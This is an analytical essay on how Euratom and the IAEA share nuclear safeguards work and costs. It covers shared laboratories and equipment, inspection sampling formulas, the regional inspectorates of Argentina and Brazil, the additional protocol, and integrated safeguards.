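A laboratory is expensive to build but can serve more than one inspectorate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has one in Karlsruhe, Germany, that analyses samples for both Euratom and the IAEA. Its staff also take instruments to fuel factories at Västerås in Sweden and Juzbado in Spain for the yearly inventory. They measure uranium concentration with X-rays and enrichment from gamma rays, and both inspectorates get the results during the inspection. One team can replace two rounds of shipping and analysis, the kind of duplication that Thorstensen and Chitumbo criticised.

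The Commission also put laboratories inside the reprocessing plants at Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France, which separated plutonium from spent fuel. In the early 1990s it concluded that sending samples across Europe would be too slow and expensive, according to *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010). The Sellafield laboratory cost £5.1 million to set up and could analyse up to 1,000 samples a year, with results in 48 hours, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Spread over 20 years, the set-up cost comes to £255 a sample at full capacity, or £510 at half capacity, before salaries and running costs. The magazine expected total costs to fall but gave no figure for the shipments that the laboratory replaced.

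Automation allowed for more than 1,500 samples a year at the La Hague laboratory, according to Areva's *Inauguration of the Analytical On-Site Laboratory at La Hague* (2000). But the laboratory has handled around 15,000 in over two decades, or roughly 700 a year. The Joint Research Centre sends two or three analysts there each week for about 45 weeks a year. That is 90 to 135 analyst-weeks a year, which works out to five to eight samples per analyst-week. The analysts also repair instruments and prepare chemicals, so their salaries and travel are probably a large part of the cost.

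The extra accuracy may justify the expense. Casteleyn and colleagues say that the laboratories reduced their measurement uncertainty from about 1% to below 0.1%. If a plant separated five tonnes of plutonium a year, a consistent error of 1% would be 50 kg, several times the 8 kg needed for a bomb, and an error of 0.1% would be 5 kg.

We can learn little from these two laboratories about how Euratom and the IAEA split costs, because the Commission set them up for Euratom's own inspections. The Commission's energy department owns the one at La Hague and its science service runs it, so the sharing there is mostly within the Commission.

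### The Commission's support programme

The Commission also gives the IAEA technical help through a support programme, which they set up through an exchange of letters in 1981. By 2014 the programme had taken part in 132 tasks. Gonçalves and colleagues list 47 tasks for the summer of that year, including nine on laboratory analysis and reference materials, and eight each on measurement, on seals and surveillance, and on training.

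The European Commission helps the IAEA in kind. Its Joint Research Centre develops instruments, and the IAEA has them checked for vulnerabilities before approving them for inspections. One such instrument is a seal with a unique internal pattern that inspectors read with ultrasound. Removing the seal breaks a metal link inside it. Inspectorates had installed about 900 of these seals in recent years, in countries including Canada, Pakistan and Romania. The Commission has also trained IAEA inspectors in its laboratories and adapted a news-monitoring system to cover more than 150 nuclear websites that IAEA staff used to check by hand.

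The support programme gives the IAEA tools that it can use anywhere, whereas a payment for inspections would buy person-days at European plants. The agency still has to pay the inspectors who use the tools. EU countries' compulsory dues also stay the same, even when European taxpayers pay to develop a seal that reduces the IAEA's work in Pakistan.

They do get some of the benefit, because Euratom uses many of the same instruments. If Euratom needs a new seal anyway, letting the IAEA use the design costs relatively little. Schwalbach, Schoop and colleagues (2015) say that Euratom shares, or offers to share, most results of its other research with the IAEA. Around 30% of the support programme's tasks also involve other countries' programmes, which can spread the cost further. Ten EU countries had their own programmes in 2014, and the Commission invited them to its annual review meetings so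 they could co-ordinate their work.

### Burying spent fuel in Finland

A new encapsulation plant in Finland will seal spent fuel in copper canisters, which machines will bury more than 400 metres underground in a repository called Onkalo. The IAEA, Euratom and STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, all have to know what is in each canister, so they need much the same measurements at the same place. Lam Redondo wrote in 2023, in *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories*, that the plant and the repository would be fully operational by 2025. In April 2026, the Altoona Mirror still described the sealing and burial as future operations.

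The IAEA began a project on the two facilities in 2012, and the inspectorates have worked on the facilities' safeguards since the design stage. Marko Hämäläinen of STUK says this reduces the need for retrofits and saves resources for the operator and all three bodies. His claim is plausible, but he gives no figure and does not say how they divide the costs.

Stotles' *Supply contract for the manufacturing, assembling, delivering and support* records a €430,000 Euratom contract for tomography equipment, which uses gamma rays to image the inside of a spent fuel assembly. If three bodies shared one such contract instead of each signing their own, they would save up to €860,000 of the €1.29 million total, less the cost of authentication and spares.

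Inspectors could also use equipment that an encapsulation plant needs anyway. Finch and colleagues studied this for a plant of Swedish design, where the cranes can record the weight of each load and the direction it moves. This would help inspectors follow the fuel through the plant. The data are unlikely to be commercially sensitive, so the operator has less reason to withhold them.

Once a canister is underground, nobody can measure its contents again. An error in a shared detector would therefore leave all three bodies with the same wrong record permanently, which is a good reason to pay for a second measurement by a different method. Inspectors may also scan the weld on each lid with a laser. Every weld has its own fine surface pattern, so a canister that had been opened and rewelded would no longer match its record.

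The repository should operate for about 100 years. If each generation of review software lasts as long as GARS did, the inspectorates will use about five in that time, so an agreement on who buys the first cameras will cover only a small part of the eventual cost.

### When sharing saves money

Tolk and Zendel warn that authentication can make a shared device cost more than separate ones, especially when engineers try to add protection to a finished design. Adding it that late can be expensive or even impossible.

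In an invented example, a camera system costs €160,000 to buy and run for ten years, and sharing it adds €40,000 for authentication.

| Arrangement | Euratom pays | IAEA pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own system | €160,000 | €160,000 | €320,000 |
| Shared, and Euratom pays for everything | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Shared, with an equal split | €100,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
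| Shared, and the IAEA pays for the authentication | €80,000 | €120,000 | €200,000 |

Sharing saves €120,000 overall, but Euratom loses €40,000 if it pays the full cost. In the last two arrangements, both Euratom and the IAEA save money. If authentication cost more than €160,000, separate systems would be cheaper.

Much of the cost of authentication comes from designing and testing each type of device. Spending €1.2 million on this adds only €1,000 to each of 1,200 cameras, but for a one-off detector the whole cost falls on a single unit. Sharing therefore probably makes most sense for standard equipment, or for a special instrument that is very expensive to duplicate.

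A shared device is also a common point of failure. If each camera has a 2% chance of failing between visits, and failures are independent, two separate cameras have a 0.04% chance of both failing. With a single shared camera, there is a 2% chance that both inspectorates lose coverage. They could instead install two cameras and share all the recordings. That costs about as much as separate systems, plus authentication, but each inspectorate then loses coverage only if both cameras fail. A design flaw could still disable both cameras at once.

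### Equipment that stayed separate

Euratom and the IAEA have kept some of their equipment separate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre bought a large mass spectrometer, partly with Euratom safeguards money, to analyse tiny uranium particles. The IAEA has the same model in its laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. The Centre's machine also analyses IAEA samples, so having two adds capacity as well as letting the IAEA do its own analysis. The two bodies also have different systems for collecting data from instruments. Euratom needs one that works without the IAEA, because it inspects many French plants alone.

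Euratom and the IAEA own separate machines, but their results aren't fully independent. The IAEA's laboratories regularly check their instruments with the Joint Research Centre's reference materials, which are samples of known composition. If the centre certified a sample wrongly, laboratories in Karlsruhe and Seibersdorf could make the same error on different machines. Reference materials from another supplier would help to expose the error.

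## Why the IAEA must still reach its own conclusion

Euratom and the IAEA can share cameras and laboratories, but each must still make its own finding about whether any nuclear material is missing. This limits how much the IAEA can save. If it accepted every Euratom result without question, it could send its inspectors elsewhere, but its finding about Germany, for example, would no longer be independent. It would have to redo all of Euratom's work if it accepted none of the results.

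### Partnership without delegation

Hans Blix took a position between these extremes in June 1992, less than two months after signing the New Partnership Approach. In a statement to the IAEA's Board, quoted by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, he assumed that member states would accept a genuine partnership with Euratom, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The partnership had to give the IAEA all the information it needed and let it draw independent conclusions.

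On the quarterly reactor visits, a Euratom inspector can collect a sealed camera unit because IAEA staff later review the recordings and can tell whether anyone has tampered with the unit. If Euratom alone reviewed the recordings and reported only that nothing unusual had happened, the IAEA would have delegated the task.

Blix was talking about what governments would accept, but he also had legal reasons for caution. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) quotes the standard terms for safeguards agreements, which give the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards "will be applied". Those words alone might let the agency just make sure that somebody else applies safeguards. The 1973 agreement leaves less room for that reading because it also requires the IAEA to make independent measurements.

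Delegation would also partly reverse the IAEA's original role. In the 1950s, some countries that exported nuclear material sent their own inspectors to check how buyers used it. Carlson and colleagues explain that these countries began to hand their inspections over to the IAEA as it developed its system.

### The case for relying more on Euratom

The European Commission employs Euratom's inspectors directly. Mildenstein argues in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin that this guarantees the greatest possible independence, because no member state can influence them. The Court of Justice can also review the Commission's actions.

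To hide a diversion with Euratom's help, a German government would have to persuade an institution that also serves 26 other countries. Most of them would have strong reasons to refuse, and neighbours can be the inspectors most motivated to catch a diversion. Some of Euratom's founders wanted safeguards partly to stop Germany from building a bomb.

Euratom also checks what operators declare. It verifies inventories and shipments, analyses samples, evaluates each plant's material balance and follows up discrepancies. The IAEA therefore receives figures that trained inspectors have already checked.

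According to *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards*, the Commission's quality management system should make its processes transparent, so that the IAEA can have an appropriate level of confidence in the results. Ciccarello and Beuseling (2015), in *EURATOM Safeguards*, list greater confidence in Euratom's conclusions among the Commission's aims. Good records of procedure are better evidence against carelessness than against deliberate concealment, because an inspectorate could follow every written step and still leave out an awkward result.

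### The case against

Critics of Euratom's 1958 deal with the United States called the arrangement "self-inspection". The objection still has some force, because Euratom is independent of each European government but not of all of them together. The Russian or Japanese government may worry less that Germany would fool the Commission than that the Commission and its member states would cover up a scandal together. A single region would find it harder to do that at the IAEA.

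The two bodies also check for different things. Euratom looks for any use of nuclear material that differs from what its users declared, while the IAEA looks for diversion to nuclear weapons. Mildenstein describes the purpose of Euratom safeguards as economic rather than non-proliferation, although they help with both. Euratom's mission to promote the nuclear industry it inspects is a weak reason to prefer the IAEA, which also has the job of promoting nuclear energy.

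Equal treatment is a harder problem. If the IAEA accepted Euratom's findings as its own, other regional groups and individual countries with large inspectorates could ask for the same. The agency would have to tell some of them that it trusted them less than Euratom. Sterling Cole criticized American policy in 1958 for making this kind of distinction.

Supporters of relying more on Euratom can answer that the IAEA may apply the same test to everyone and still get different results. The 1973 agreement already lists factors for such a test, including the independence of Euratom's system and the promptness of its reports. I think this justifies inspecting less in Europe, but not stopping. Without any checks of its own, the IAEA could not tell if Euratom no longer passed the test.

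### How many items the IAEA has to re-check

The IAEA doesn't need to repeat every measurement to have a good chance of finding a large diversion. The safeguards manual of the IAEA (1982) gives a formula for the number of items to check. Suppose a store holds *N* containers, of which *d* are false, meaning that their contents do not match the records. An inspector checks *n* of them at random. Each false container has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the check, so the chance that all of them escape is roughly

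(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

If the IAEA will accept a probability *b* of missing them all, it can set this expression equal to *b* and solve for *n*:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

The agency calculates *d* from the amount of material it wants to protect, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If each container holds 0.8 kg, a thief has to empty ten of them, so *d* is 10. For a store of 200 such containers and a 5% chance of missing the theft, the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.05^0.1), or about 52, so the IAEA can re-check roughly a quarter of the containers.

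The share rises steeply when there are fewer false containers to find.

| False containers among 200 | Containers to check | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 14% |
| 10 | 52 | 26% |
| 5 | 91 | 46% |
| 2 | 156 | 78% |
| 1 | 190 | 95% |

If each container held 8 kg of plutonium, a thief would need only one, and the IAEA would have to check nearly the whole store.

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because it treats each false container's chance of escaping the checks as independent of the others. An exact calculation for the store with ten false containers gives 51 checks instead of 52. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method needs at most three fewer samples in all cases relevant to safeguards. This difference matters when each sample requires expensive laboratory work, but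 it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

### When the formula fails

The result holds only if the inspector's choice is truly random. If the operator can predict which 52 containers the inspector will pick, it can put the false ones among the other 148. The chance of finding them then falls from 95% to zero, however carefully the inspector measures.

Measurements also have to be reliable. If an instrument detects a false container only 80% of the time, the IAEA needs about 65 checks to keep the same 95% chance of success. If only one container is false, the IAEA has just an 80% chance of finding it even if it checks all 200.

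A thief can make measurement harder by taking a little from many containers. A thief who took a tenth of the plutonium from each would have to open 100 of them. By the formula, checking six containers would then be enough to include at least one of those, but inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to notice a 10% loss. The manual mentions a much cruder test, which is to tip a container and feel whether its weight is roughly right. That might expose a container that is more than half empty, but not one that is 90% full. Inspectors therefore combine many quick tests with a few precise ones.

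Finally, nobody may alter the items between selection and measurement. If an inspector selects the containers in the afternoon and measures them the next morning, the operator has a night to refill any empty ones. The inspector has to measure them straight away, seal them or keep them under a camera.

Under the manual's definition, finding a single false item counts as detection, but it does not prove theft, since a clerk may have copied a number wrongly. The IAEA then has to investigate, for example by estimating how the error affects the amount of material unaccounted for.

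### How much credit to give Euratom

If the IAEA counts only its own measurements, it needs 52 checks whether Euratom has measured every container or none. Choosing the 52 from containers that Euratom has already sampled doesn't reduce the number, because a random part of a random sample is just a smaller random sample of the store. The number falls only if the IAEA gives some weight to Euratom's measurements.

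Suppose the IAEA wants at most a 5% chance that both inspectorates miss the ten false containers. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss them is the product of their separate chances.

| Chance that Euratom misses the diversion, in the IAEA's judgement | Chance of missing it that the IAEA can accept for itself | IAEA checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 52 |
| 50% | 10% | 42 |
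| 25% | 20% | 30 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 |

The bottom row is delegation. The IAEA would trust Euratom so much that it did no checks at all.

The dispute over reliance is largely about whether Euratom's and the IAEA's checks would fail independently. They might if Euratom missed the false containers through bad luck or carelessness. But if Euratom were hiding them, its checks would offer no protection, and the IAEA's 14 checks would have only about an even chance of finding one. Giving Euratom credit for its technical skill saves a great deal of work, but it leaves the IAEA weakest against concealment by Euratom, which is what most worries governments outside Europe.

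*Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IAEA accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion when a country is more credible and the plant is less sensitive. Partly reducing checks in this way fits Blix's position, provided that the IAEA keeps making some checks of its own.

### Argentina, Brazil and Japan

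Cole's fear that Latin America would copy Euratom came partly true in 1991, when Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). But that December, the two countries and ABACC signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994.

Its terms closely resemble those for Euratom, including the duties to measure independently and to avoid unnecessary duplication. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) argues that the two agencies have been able to share methods and equipment even though they must reach separate conclusions. They have agreed on around forty sets of procedures for using equipment jointly, and they plan their purchases together. Their guidelines for co-ordinating inspections also call for dividing the cost of shared activities appropriately. The 1973 European agreement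 has no formula for dividing such costs.

ABACC has a weaker claim to independence than Euratom in one respect. The Brazilian and Argentine governments supply its inspectors, who are not permanent employees, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC)*. These inspectors may therefore depend on a national employer, unlike Euratom inspectors, who have careers at the Commission. The co-ordination guidelines allow for this by listing ABACC's "functional independence" among the factors that can change how the agencies divide their work.

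In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections, which took 889 inspector-days. That total includes preparation and follow-up, so it isn't comparable with the IAEA's person-days in Europe. Over three decades, the two countries' uranium stock tripled and their plutonium stock grew fivefold, while ABACC kept the same number of officers. This suggests that ABACC became more efficient, but Marzo and colleagues do not say how many days the IAEA saved.

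Argentina and Brazil also kept their national safeguards authorities, so ABACC is an additional inspectorate. An Argentine plant has to satisfy national, regional and international officials.

Japan has no regional inspectorate. It set up the Nuclear Material Control Center, a technical support organisation for safeguards, in 1972 and concluded its own agreement with the IAEA in 1977, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the country's nuclear regulator. The regulator's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2024* records 1,912 person-days of national inspection that year, down from 2,046 in 2023. The center's inspectors accounted for 1,798 of the 2024 person-days, or 94%.

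The IAEA has less reason to rely on a national system, however competent, than on a regional one. Japan's government is responsible for the national inspections, so to hide a diversion it would need only the help of its own inspection system, whereas Argentina would also have to deceive or persuade Brazil. The IAEA can still use Japan's accounts as a starting point.

The Japanese table covers only national inspections, so it doesn't show what the IAEA saved either. The European record is clearer because it shows that IAEA effort fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to 1,200.

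### When the IAEA inspects without Euratom

If the "one job, one person" rule lets a Euratom inspector make a reactor visit for both bodies, it should let an IAEA inspector do the same. But Mildenstein calls attempts to apply the rule in full without Euratom's involvement "legally complex".

Her objection rests on Article 14 of the Protocol, under which the IAEA inspects at the same time as Euratom and attends only "certain" Euratom inspections. This wording implies that Euratom can carry out other inspections alone, but the IAEA has no matching permission.

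The IAEA can reply that it is meant to make some unannounced inspections, since the agreement requires it to minimise the practical difficulties of such visits. An unannounced visit becomes less useful as more organisations learn about it beforehand. The IAEA also has its own obligation to see that safeguards are applied, which it could hardly meet if Euratom could block a visit by having nobody available.

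Neither argument settles the matter. A duty to limit practical difficulties shows that surprise visits are lawful, but not that they can take place without Euratom. The Protocol's wording supports Mildenstein's view, although a rule that requires the IAEA to warn its partner is hard to reconcile with surprise inspections.

Euratom's role varies with the type of inspection. It must take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections, but the IAEA announces them only 24 to 48 hours ahead. Euratom therefore keeps inspectors on standby, which requires extra information from the IAEA. For some fully unannounced inspections, IAEA inspectors have gone alone without telling the Commission first.

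The legal question affects the cost. For the 40 reactors with three interim visits a year, an equal split would give each body 60 visits, or 120 trips in total. If Euratom had to accompany the IAEA on all of the IAEA's visits, the total would rise to 180 trips. Euratom would again make all 120 visits and save nothing, while the IAEA would keep its full saving. Standby inspectors add a further cost, because the Commission has to pay them and keep them available even if the IAEA never calls on them.

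Euratom would also face a delegation problem if it left inspections to the IAEA. The Euratom treaty requires the Commission to "satisfy itself" that material stays in its declared uses, so the Commission would need a reason to trust what an IAEA inspector found. South Korea faced a similar difficulty. According to Lee and colleagues, its national inspections used to adopt the results of the IAEA's on-site inspections, but an amended national rule now requires the country to do its own on-site verification. The researchers responded by designing a sampling method that needs fewer measurements than the IAEA's.

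Euratom and the IAEA could try to settle the question in their Subsidiary Arrangements, which can list tasks for the IAEA to do itself. The arrangements could specify which visits the IAEA may make alone and what evidence it must give Euratom afterwards. But they cannot change the agreement, so if Article 14 requires both bodies to inspect at the same time, only an amendment approved by every state would settle it.

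## What changed when the IAEA began to look for undeclared activities

The inspection work that Euratom and the IAEA divided between them in 1992 all concerned material that operators had declared. Iraq had shown that a government could keep its declared plants in order while building a weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA therefore sought new powers to look for undeclared activities. Euratom was poorly placed to share this work because its system starts from operators' accounts.

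### Three parties with duties to report

The IAEA's new powers come from the additional protocol, which its Board approved as a model in 1997. The version for Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states took effect on 30 April 2004, after all of them had ratified it. The protocol covers things that accounting reports leave out, such as buildings, research, equipment and plans. For example, a laboratory that studies enrichment without using uranium has no material to report to Euratom, but the protocol covers its research.

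Under the 1973 agreement, the Commission collected the information and passed it on. The protocol divides this work, as Mildenstein explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin.

| Who reports | What the IAEA receives |
|---|---|
| Member states | Fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, trade in nuclear-related items, operations at nuclear plants that matter for safeguards, and ten-year plans for the fuel cycle |
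| The Commission | The location, status and estimated output of uranium mines and of plants that concentrate uranium or thorium, stocks and shipments of material too raw to make into fuel or enrich, and material exempt from safeguards |
| Both together | A map of each nuclear site with a description of every building, the location of the more radioactive waste on which safeguards have ended, and answers to the IAEA's follow-up questions |

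This division follows the limits of Euratom's powers. The Commission can order a company to account for its uranium, but a factory that makes parts for enrichment machines may hold none, so its government has to ask for the information.

Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, explains that under the 2005 regulation each state named a representative for every nuclear site. The representative collected the information for the site description and sent it to the Commission, while the operators remained responsible for its accuracy.

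The protocol therefore made national governments a third group that had to pay for safeguards work. EU law doesn't require a country to have its own safeguards authority. Sweden and Finland kept theirs when they joined the EU, but Södersten found that Germany and Spain had no separate one. All four still needed somebody to gather information about research and exports. Some governments used side letters to pass part of this work to the Commission, which saved them effort but gave the Commission tasks outside its usual field.

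Extending the arrangement to new members also took time. Ten countries joined the EU the day after the protocol took effect and had to join the common safeguards agreement too. Poland did so in March 2007, Hungary and Malta that July, and Lithuania in January 2008, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission activities carried out in 2007* (2008). The Commission had opened infringement procedures against new members that had not yet joined, and the Czech case was still open.

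### Why Euratom had a minor part in the search

The IAEA checks the new declarations through "complementary access". Its inspectors can visit decommissioned plants, any place on a nuclear site, and the other locations that states have declared. They can make some visits with two hours' notice or less. They can also take environmental samples at any location the IAEA specifies, to look for the traces that work with nuclear material tends to leave on nearby surfaces.

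Euratom does not routinely take such samples. Mildenstein describes the Commission's role under the protocol as an "information broker" between the member states and the IAEA. The Commission passes on declarations but has no duty to check whether they are complete.

Mildenstein thinks there are strong arguments that Euratom's inspection powers under its own treaty cover undeclared material. She finds it equally plausible that they don't, because the founders did not design Euratom as a classic non-proliferation body. Even if the powers do cover undeclared material, they concern nuclear material, so they would be of little use against a workshop that makes centrifuge parts and has no uranium.

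Commission inspectors nevertheless took part in some of the IAEA's complementary access visits in 2007. The case for sending them is weaker than for an ordinary inspection. At a fuel factory, a Euratom inspector can weigh containers that the IAEA would otherwise have to weigh. When the IAEA is looking for undeclared activities, it needs to see the rooms for itself, so a Euratom inspector probably saves it very little work. Taking part does let the Commission learn at once if something is wrong, and the Commission has the power to make the operator correct it.

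### Fewer visits, with less warning

The search for undeclared activities added work, but its results allowed the IAEA to do less of its old work. The clearest case is spent fuel, which contains plutonium that nobody can use in a weapon without a plant to separate it from the rest of the fuel. As long as a country might have a hidden separation plant, the IAEA has reason to check its spent fuel every three months. If the agency is confident that the country has no such plant, a yearly check can be enough, because anyone who diverted the fuel would first have to build one.

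The "broader conclusion" is the IAEA's finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. A state needs this finding and an additional protocol before it can move to integrated safeguards. Reaching the conclusion can take several years of closer scrutiny, which raises the IAEA's costs before integrated safeguards can lower them.

The arrangements of January 2010 covered all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities. They did not cover France and Britain, according to World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal* (2010), so they applied to 12 of the 14 EU countries that then had nuclear power. Olli Heinonen, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said in the IAEA announcement that the new approach reduced the burden on states and the IAEA's own inspection effort, but he did not mention Euratom's effort.

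Södersten calls the arrangement a quid pro quo, in which states get fewer routine inspections but accept visits at short notice or with no notice. The surprise makes up for some of the lost visits. If inspectors always come in March, June and September, an operator could remove fuel in April and have two months to hide the loss. With random dates, an inspector might arrive the next day. A few random visits can therefore put every reactor at some risk of inspection, although most will not receive one in a given year.

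Random visits suit the IAEA better than Euratom, because the IAEA chooses the date and Euratom has to keep inspectors on stand-by to join at 24 to 48 hours' notice.

An invented example shows how the costs can diverge. Suppose Euratom and the IAEA had planned to split 120 quarterly visits to 40 reactors equally. Each visit takes one inspector two days, including travel, so each body would spend 120 days a year on its 60 visits. Integrated safeguards then replace all of these visits with 12 random ones that both bodies attend, which take each body 24 days. Euratom also keeps two inspectors on call for 250 working days a year, a total of 500 on-call days.

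| Arrangement | IAEA, days a year | Euratom, days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly visits, split equally | 120 | 120 |
| Random visits, and being on call costs nothing | 24 | 24 |
| Random visits, and being on call uses up 10% of each day | 24 | 74 |
| Random visits, and being on call uses up 20% of each day | 24 | 124 |
| Random visits, and being on call uses up 50% of each day | 24 | 274 |

The IAEA saves 96 days in every case. Euratom breaks even if being on call takes about 19% of an inspector's day. An inspector who reviews camera recordings in Luxembourg while waiting may lose much less, while one who has to turn down every trip to a plant in case the IAEA calls may lose more.

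It is uncertain how integrated safeguards divided costs and savings between the IAEA and Euratom. Mildenstein, citing a conversation with a Euratom inspector, reports that the reform reduced routine visits but that random visits made Euratom's planning harder. Euratom therefore got some of the saving, so the reform did not simply shift costs to it. But EU countries pay for all of the stand-by time, while the IAEA, with its fixed budget, can use the days it saves anywhere in the world.

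The IAEA could reduce the stand-by cost by telling Euratom earlier which weeks or regions it is considering. Euratom would then need fewer people on call, but the plan would be more likely to leak to an operator.

### How many inspection days the IAEA saved

The IAEA doesn't publish a figure for what integrated safeguards saved, but its yearly totals allow a rough worldwide estimate. Its annual reports and safeguards statements for 1980 to 2022 give the person-days of inspection, the amount of nuclear material, the number of plants, the number of states with additional protocols, and the number under integrated safeguards. A linear regression on these totals estimates how inspection days change when one more state comes under integrated safeguards and the other factors stay the same.

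The estimated reduction is about 176 person-days a year for each state. Having an additional protocol is associated with an increase of similar size, which fits the expected sequence of closer scrutiny followed by lighter inspection.

Taken literally, the figure of 176 days saved per state can't be right for Europe. In the mid-1990s, the IAEA spent about 1,200 person-days a year in all the countries under the 1973 agreement together, and seven countries saving 176 days each would have exceeded that total. The regression also counts every state equally, although a country with one research reactor has far fewer inspection days to save than Germany. Worldwide, 69 states were under integrated safeguards in 2022. At 176 days each, they would have saved about 12,100 days, compared with the roughly 15,000 that inspectors spent in the field in 2021.

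The method has trouble separating the causes because it uses only 43 yearly totals for as many as eight explanatory factors, most of which rose over the same period. For example, each data link that sends readings from a plant to the IAEA's headquarters is associated with about 2.5 additional inspection days a year, yet the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved 277 days in 2010. Inspectors may have filled the saved time with other work, but more likely the links and the inspection days happened to grow in the same years.

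The result also depends on whether one counts person-days or inspections. Integrated safeguards have no clear effect on the number of inspections once the regression controls for the number of plants, the amount of material and the additional protocols. Without these controls, each state under integrated safeguards is associated with about ten fewer inspections a year, but that model explains little of the variation.

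The direction of the effect is still plausible, because ending quarterly visits must save some days. A 2004 estimate by Xerri and Nackaerts seems a better guide to its size. They put the saving at around 5% of all IAEA person-days, and around 20% at reactors and at plants that make low-enriched fuel.

None of these figures includes the time Euratom spends. If the IAEA saves 50 days in Spain and Euratom spends 50 more on stand-by, the IAEA's statistics still show a saving of 50 days. They also leave out the time analysts in Vienna spend reading the new declarations.

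### Fewer inspections by Euratom

The Commission was also rethinking how much it needed to inspect. In 2007 it sent the Council, which represents the member governments, a working document called "Implementing Euratom Treaty Safeguards". The document is classified "EU restricted", but the Commission's public summary for that year describes the general direction. Officials had written guidelines for particular installations and presented them to stakeholders. They had also drafted a recommendation on operators' accounting systems, which would provide the criteria for future audits.

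In an audit, inspectors examine how an operator produces its figures instead of weighing containers themselves. They might ask when the operator last calibrated the scales, who can change an entry in the books, and what happens when two records don't match. One audit can improve confidence in thousands of weighings, so it may be cheaper than repeating a sample of them. But it would probably not reveal that somebody had emptied a particular container last week. It also moves some of the cost to the operator, who has to document the whole system.

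The Commission adopted the recommendation in February 2009, but it isn't legally binding. Södersten, who interviewed officials in four member states, concluded that the Commission's recommendations and guidelines seem to be little used. Such audits therefore probably explain only a small part of the changes in Euratom's inspections.

The number of inspections did fall a long way.

| Year | Euratom inspectors | Inspections |
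|---|---|---|
| About 2003 | Roughly 200 | Roughly 2,000 |
| 2014 | 161 | 1,234 |
| 2016 | More than 130 | 1,167 |

Between the first two dates, inspections fell by about 38% and the number of inspectors by about 20%, while the EU grew from 15 members to 28. The 2003 figures are approximate. Part of the fall must come from the end of quarterly reactor visits, which would have stopped even if Euratom had not made its own reforms. The average inspector also did fewer than eight inspections a year, down from about ten. Longer inspections, more desk work or more time on stand-by could each explain this.

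The IAEA had reason to be wary of cuts at Euratom's inspectorate in Luxembourg, because an audit doesn't produce measurements the IAEA can use. If a Euratom inspector no longer weighs the containers, the IAEA has to weigh them itself or do without the measurements.

Member governments paid for Euratom, so they stood to gain from a smaller inspectorate. But their companies would have to prepare for audits, and the IAEA would be entitled to send more inspectors if Euratom cut too far. Governments that kept their own safeguards authority, such as Finland's, could at least make some checks themselves. Germany had no such authority, so it depended more on Euratom.

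### Plans for single states in a regional system

The IAEA also changed how it planned inspections. Under the 1992 partnership, officials had agreed on procedures for each type of plant, so inspectors would check a fuel factory in Sweden in much the same way as one in Spain. Under the state-level approach, the IAEA looks at all of a country's nuclear activities and capabilities together, then decides which checks matter most there. Two similar factories may get different inspections if only one of the two countries could enrich the uranium further.

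Södersten lists the six factors that the IAEA settled on for these plans in 2014. The first three are the state's safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state, the state's fuel cycle and technical abilities, and the quality of the state or regional accounting system. The other three are how far the IAEA can apply particular measures in the state, how well the state co-operates, and the agency's past experience.

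The approach is awkward for Euratom because the resulting plan is an internal IAEA document. Euratom helps to write the facility attachment for each plant, but not this plan. The plan doesn't extend the IAEA's legal powers, but within them the IAEA can decide without Euratom that a plant needs more or less attention. Euratom then has to fit its own schedule around that decision.

The IAEA has a good reason to plan by state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, and Euratom isn't a party to it. If the German government decided to build a weapon, it could use laboratories and factories that Euratom never inspects. Only a plan for the country as a whole would take those into account.

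Commission staff suggested in *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* that the IAEA's concept might benefit from a complementary "regional level concept", or at least from region-specific factors. The suggestion has a practical basis, since nuclear material moves between EU countries much as other goods do, and the 1973 agreement already treats the Community as one area for some purposes. The IAEA has the right to inspect material before it leaves a state or when it arrives in one, but not when the shipment is within the Community. Euratom can match both ends of such a shipment, whereas a plan for Germany alone covers only one.

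A regional plan would also have drawbacks. It might give a government credit for its neighbours' good behaviour, which is weak evidence of that government's own intentions. If the IAEA lost confidence in one member, it would have to decide whether to inspect the others more closely. Countries outside any regional system could also complain that the IAEA was favouring Europe.

In June 2011 senior managers from the IAEA and the Commission agreed to set up a joint "reflection group" to review how the two bodies worked together and how the IAEA could make better use of Euratom's system. The IAEA's 2014 factors partly meet the Commission's wishes, because they include the technical capabilities of a regional accounting system. But each plan still covers a single state, so the Commission did not get a regional level. The group's influence on the new wording is also uncertain, since the IAEA was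 responding to other member states too, some of which opposed the state-level approach.

Euratom has a say in how the IAEA carries out the plans. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018*, the IAEA must consult closely with the state or regional authority, particularly about measures at the plants. In 2016 the agency finished updating its plans for the 53 states that were under integrated safeguards at the start of 2015.

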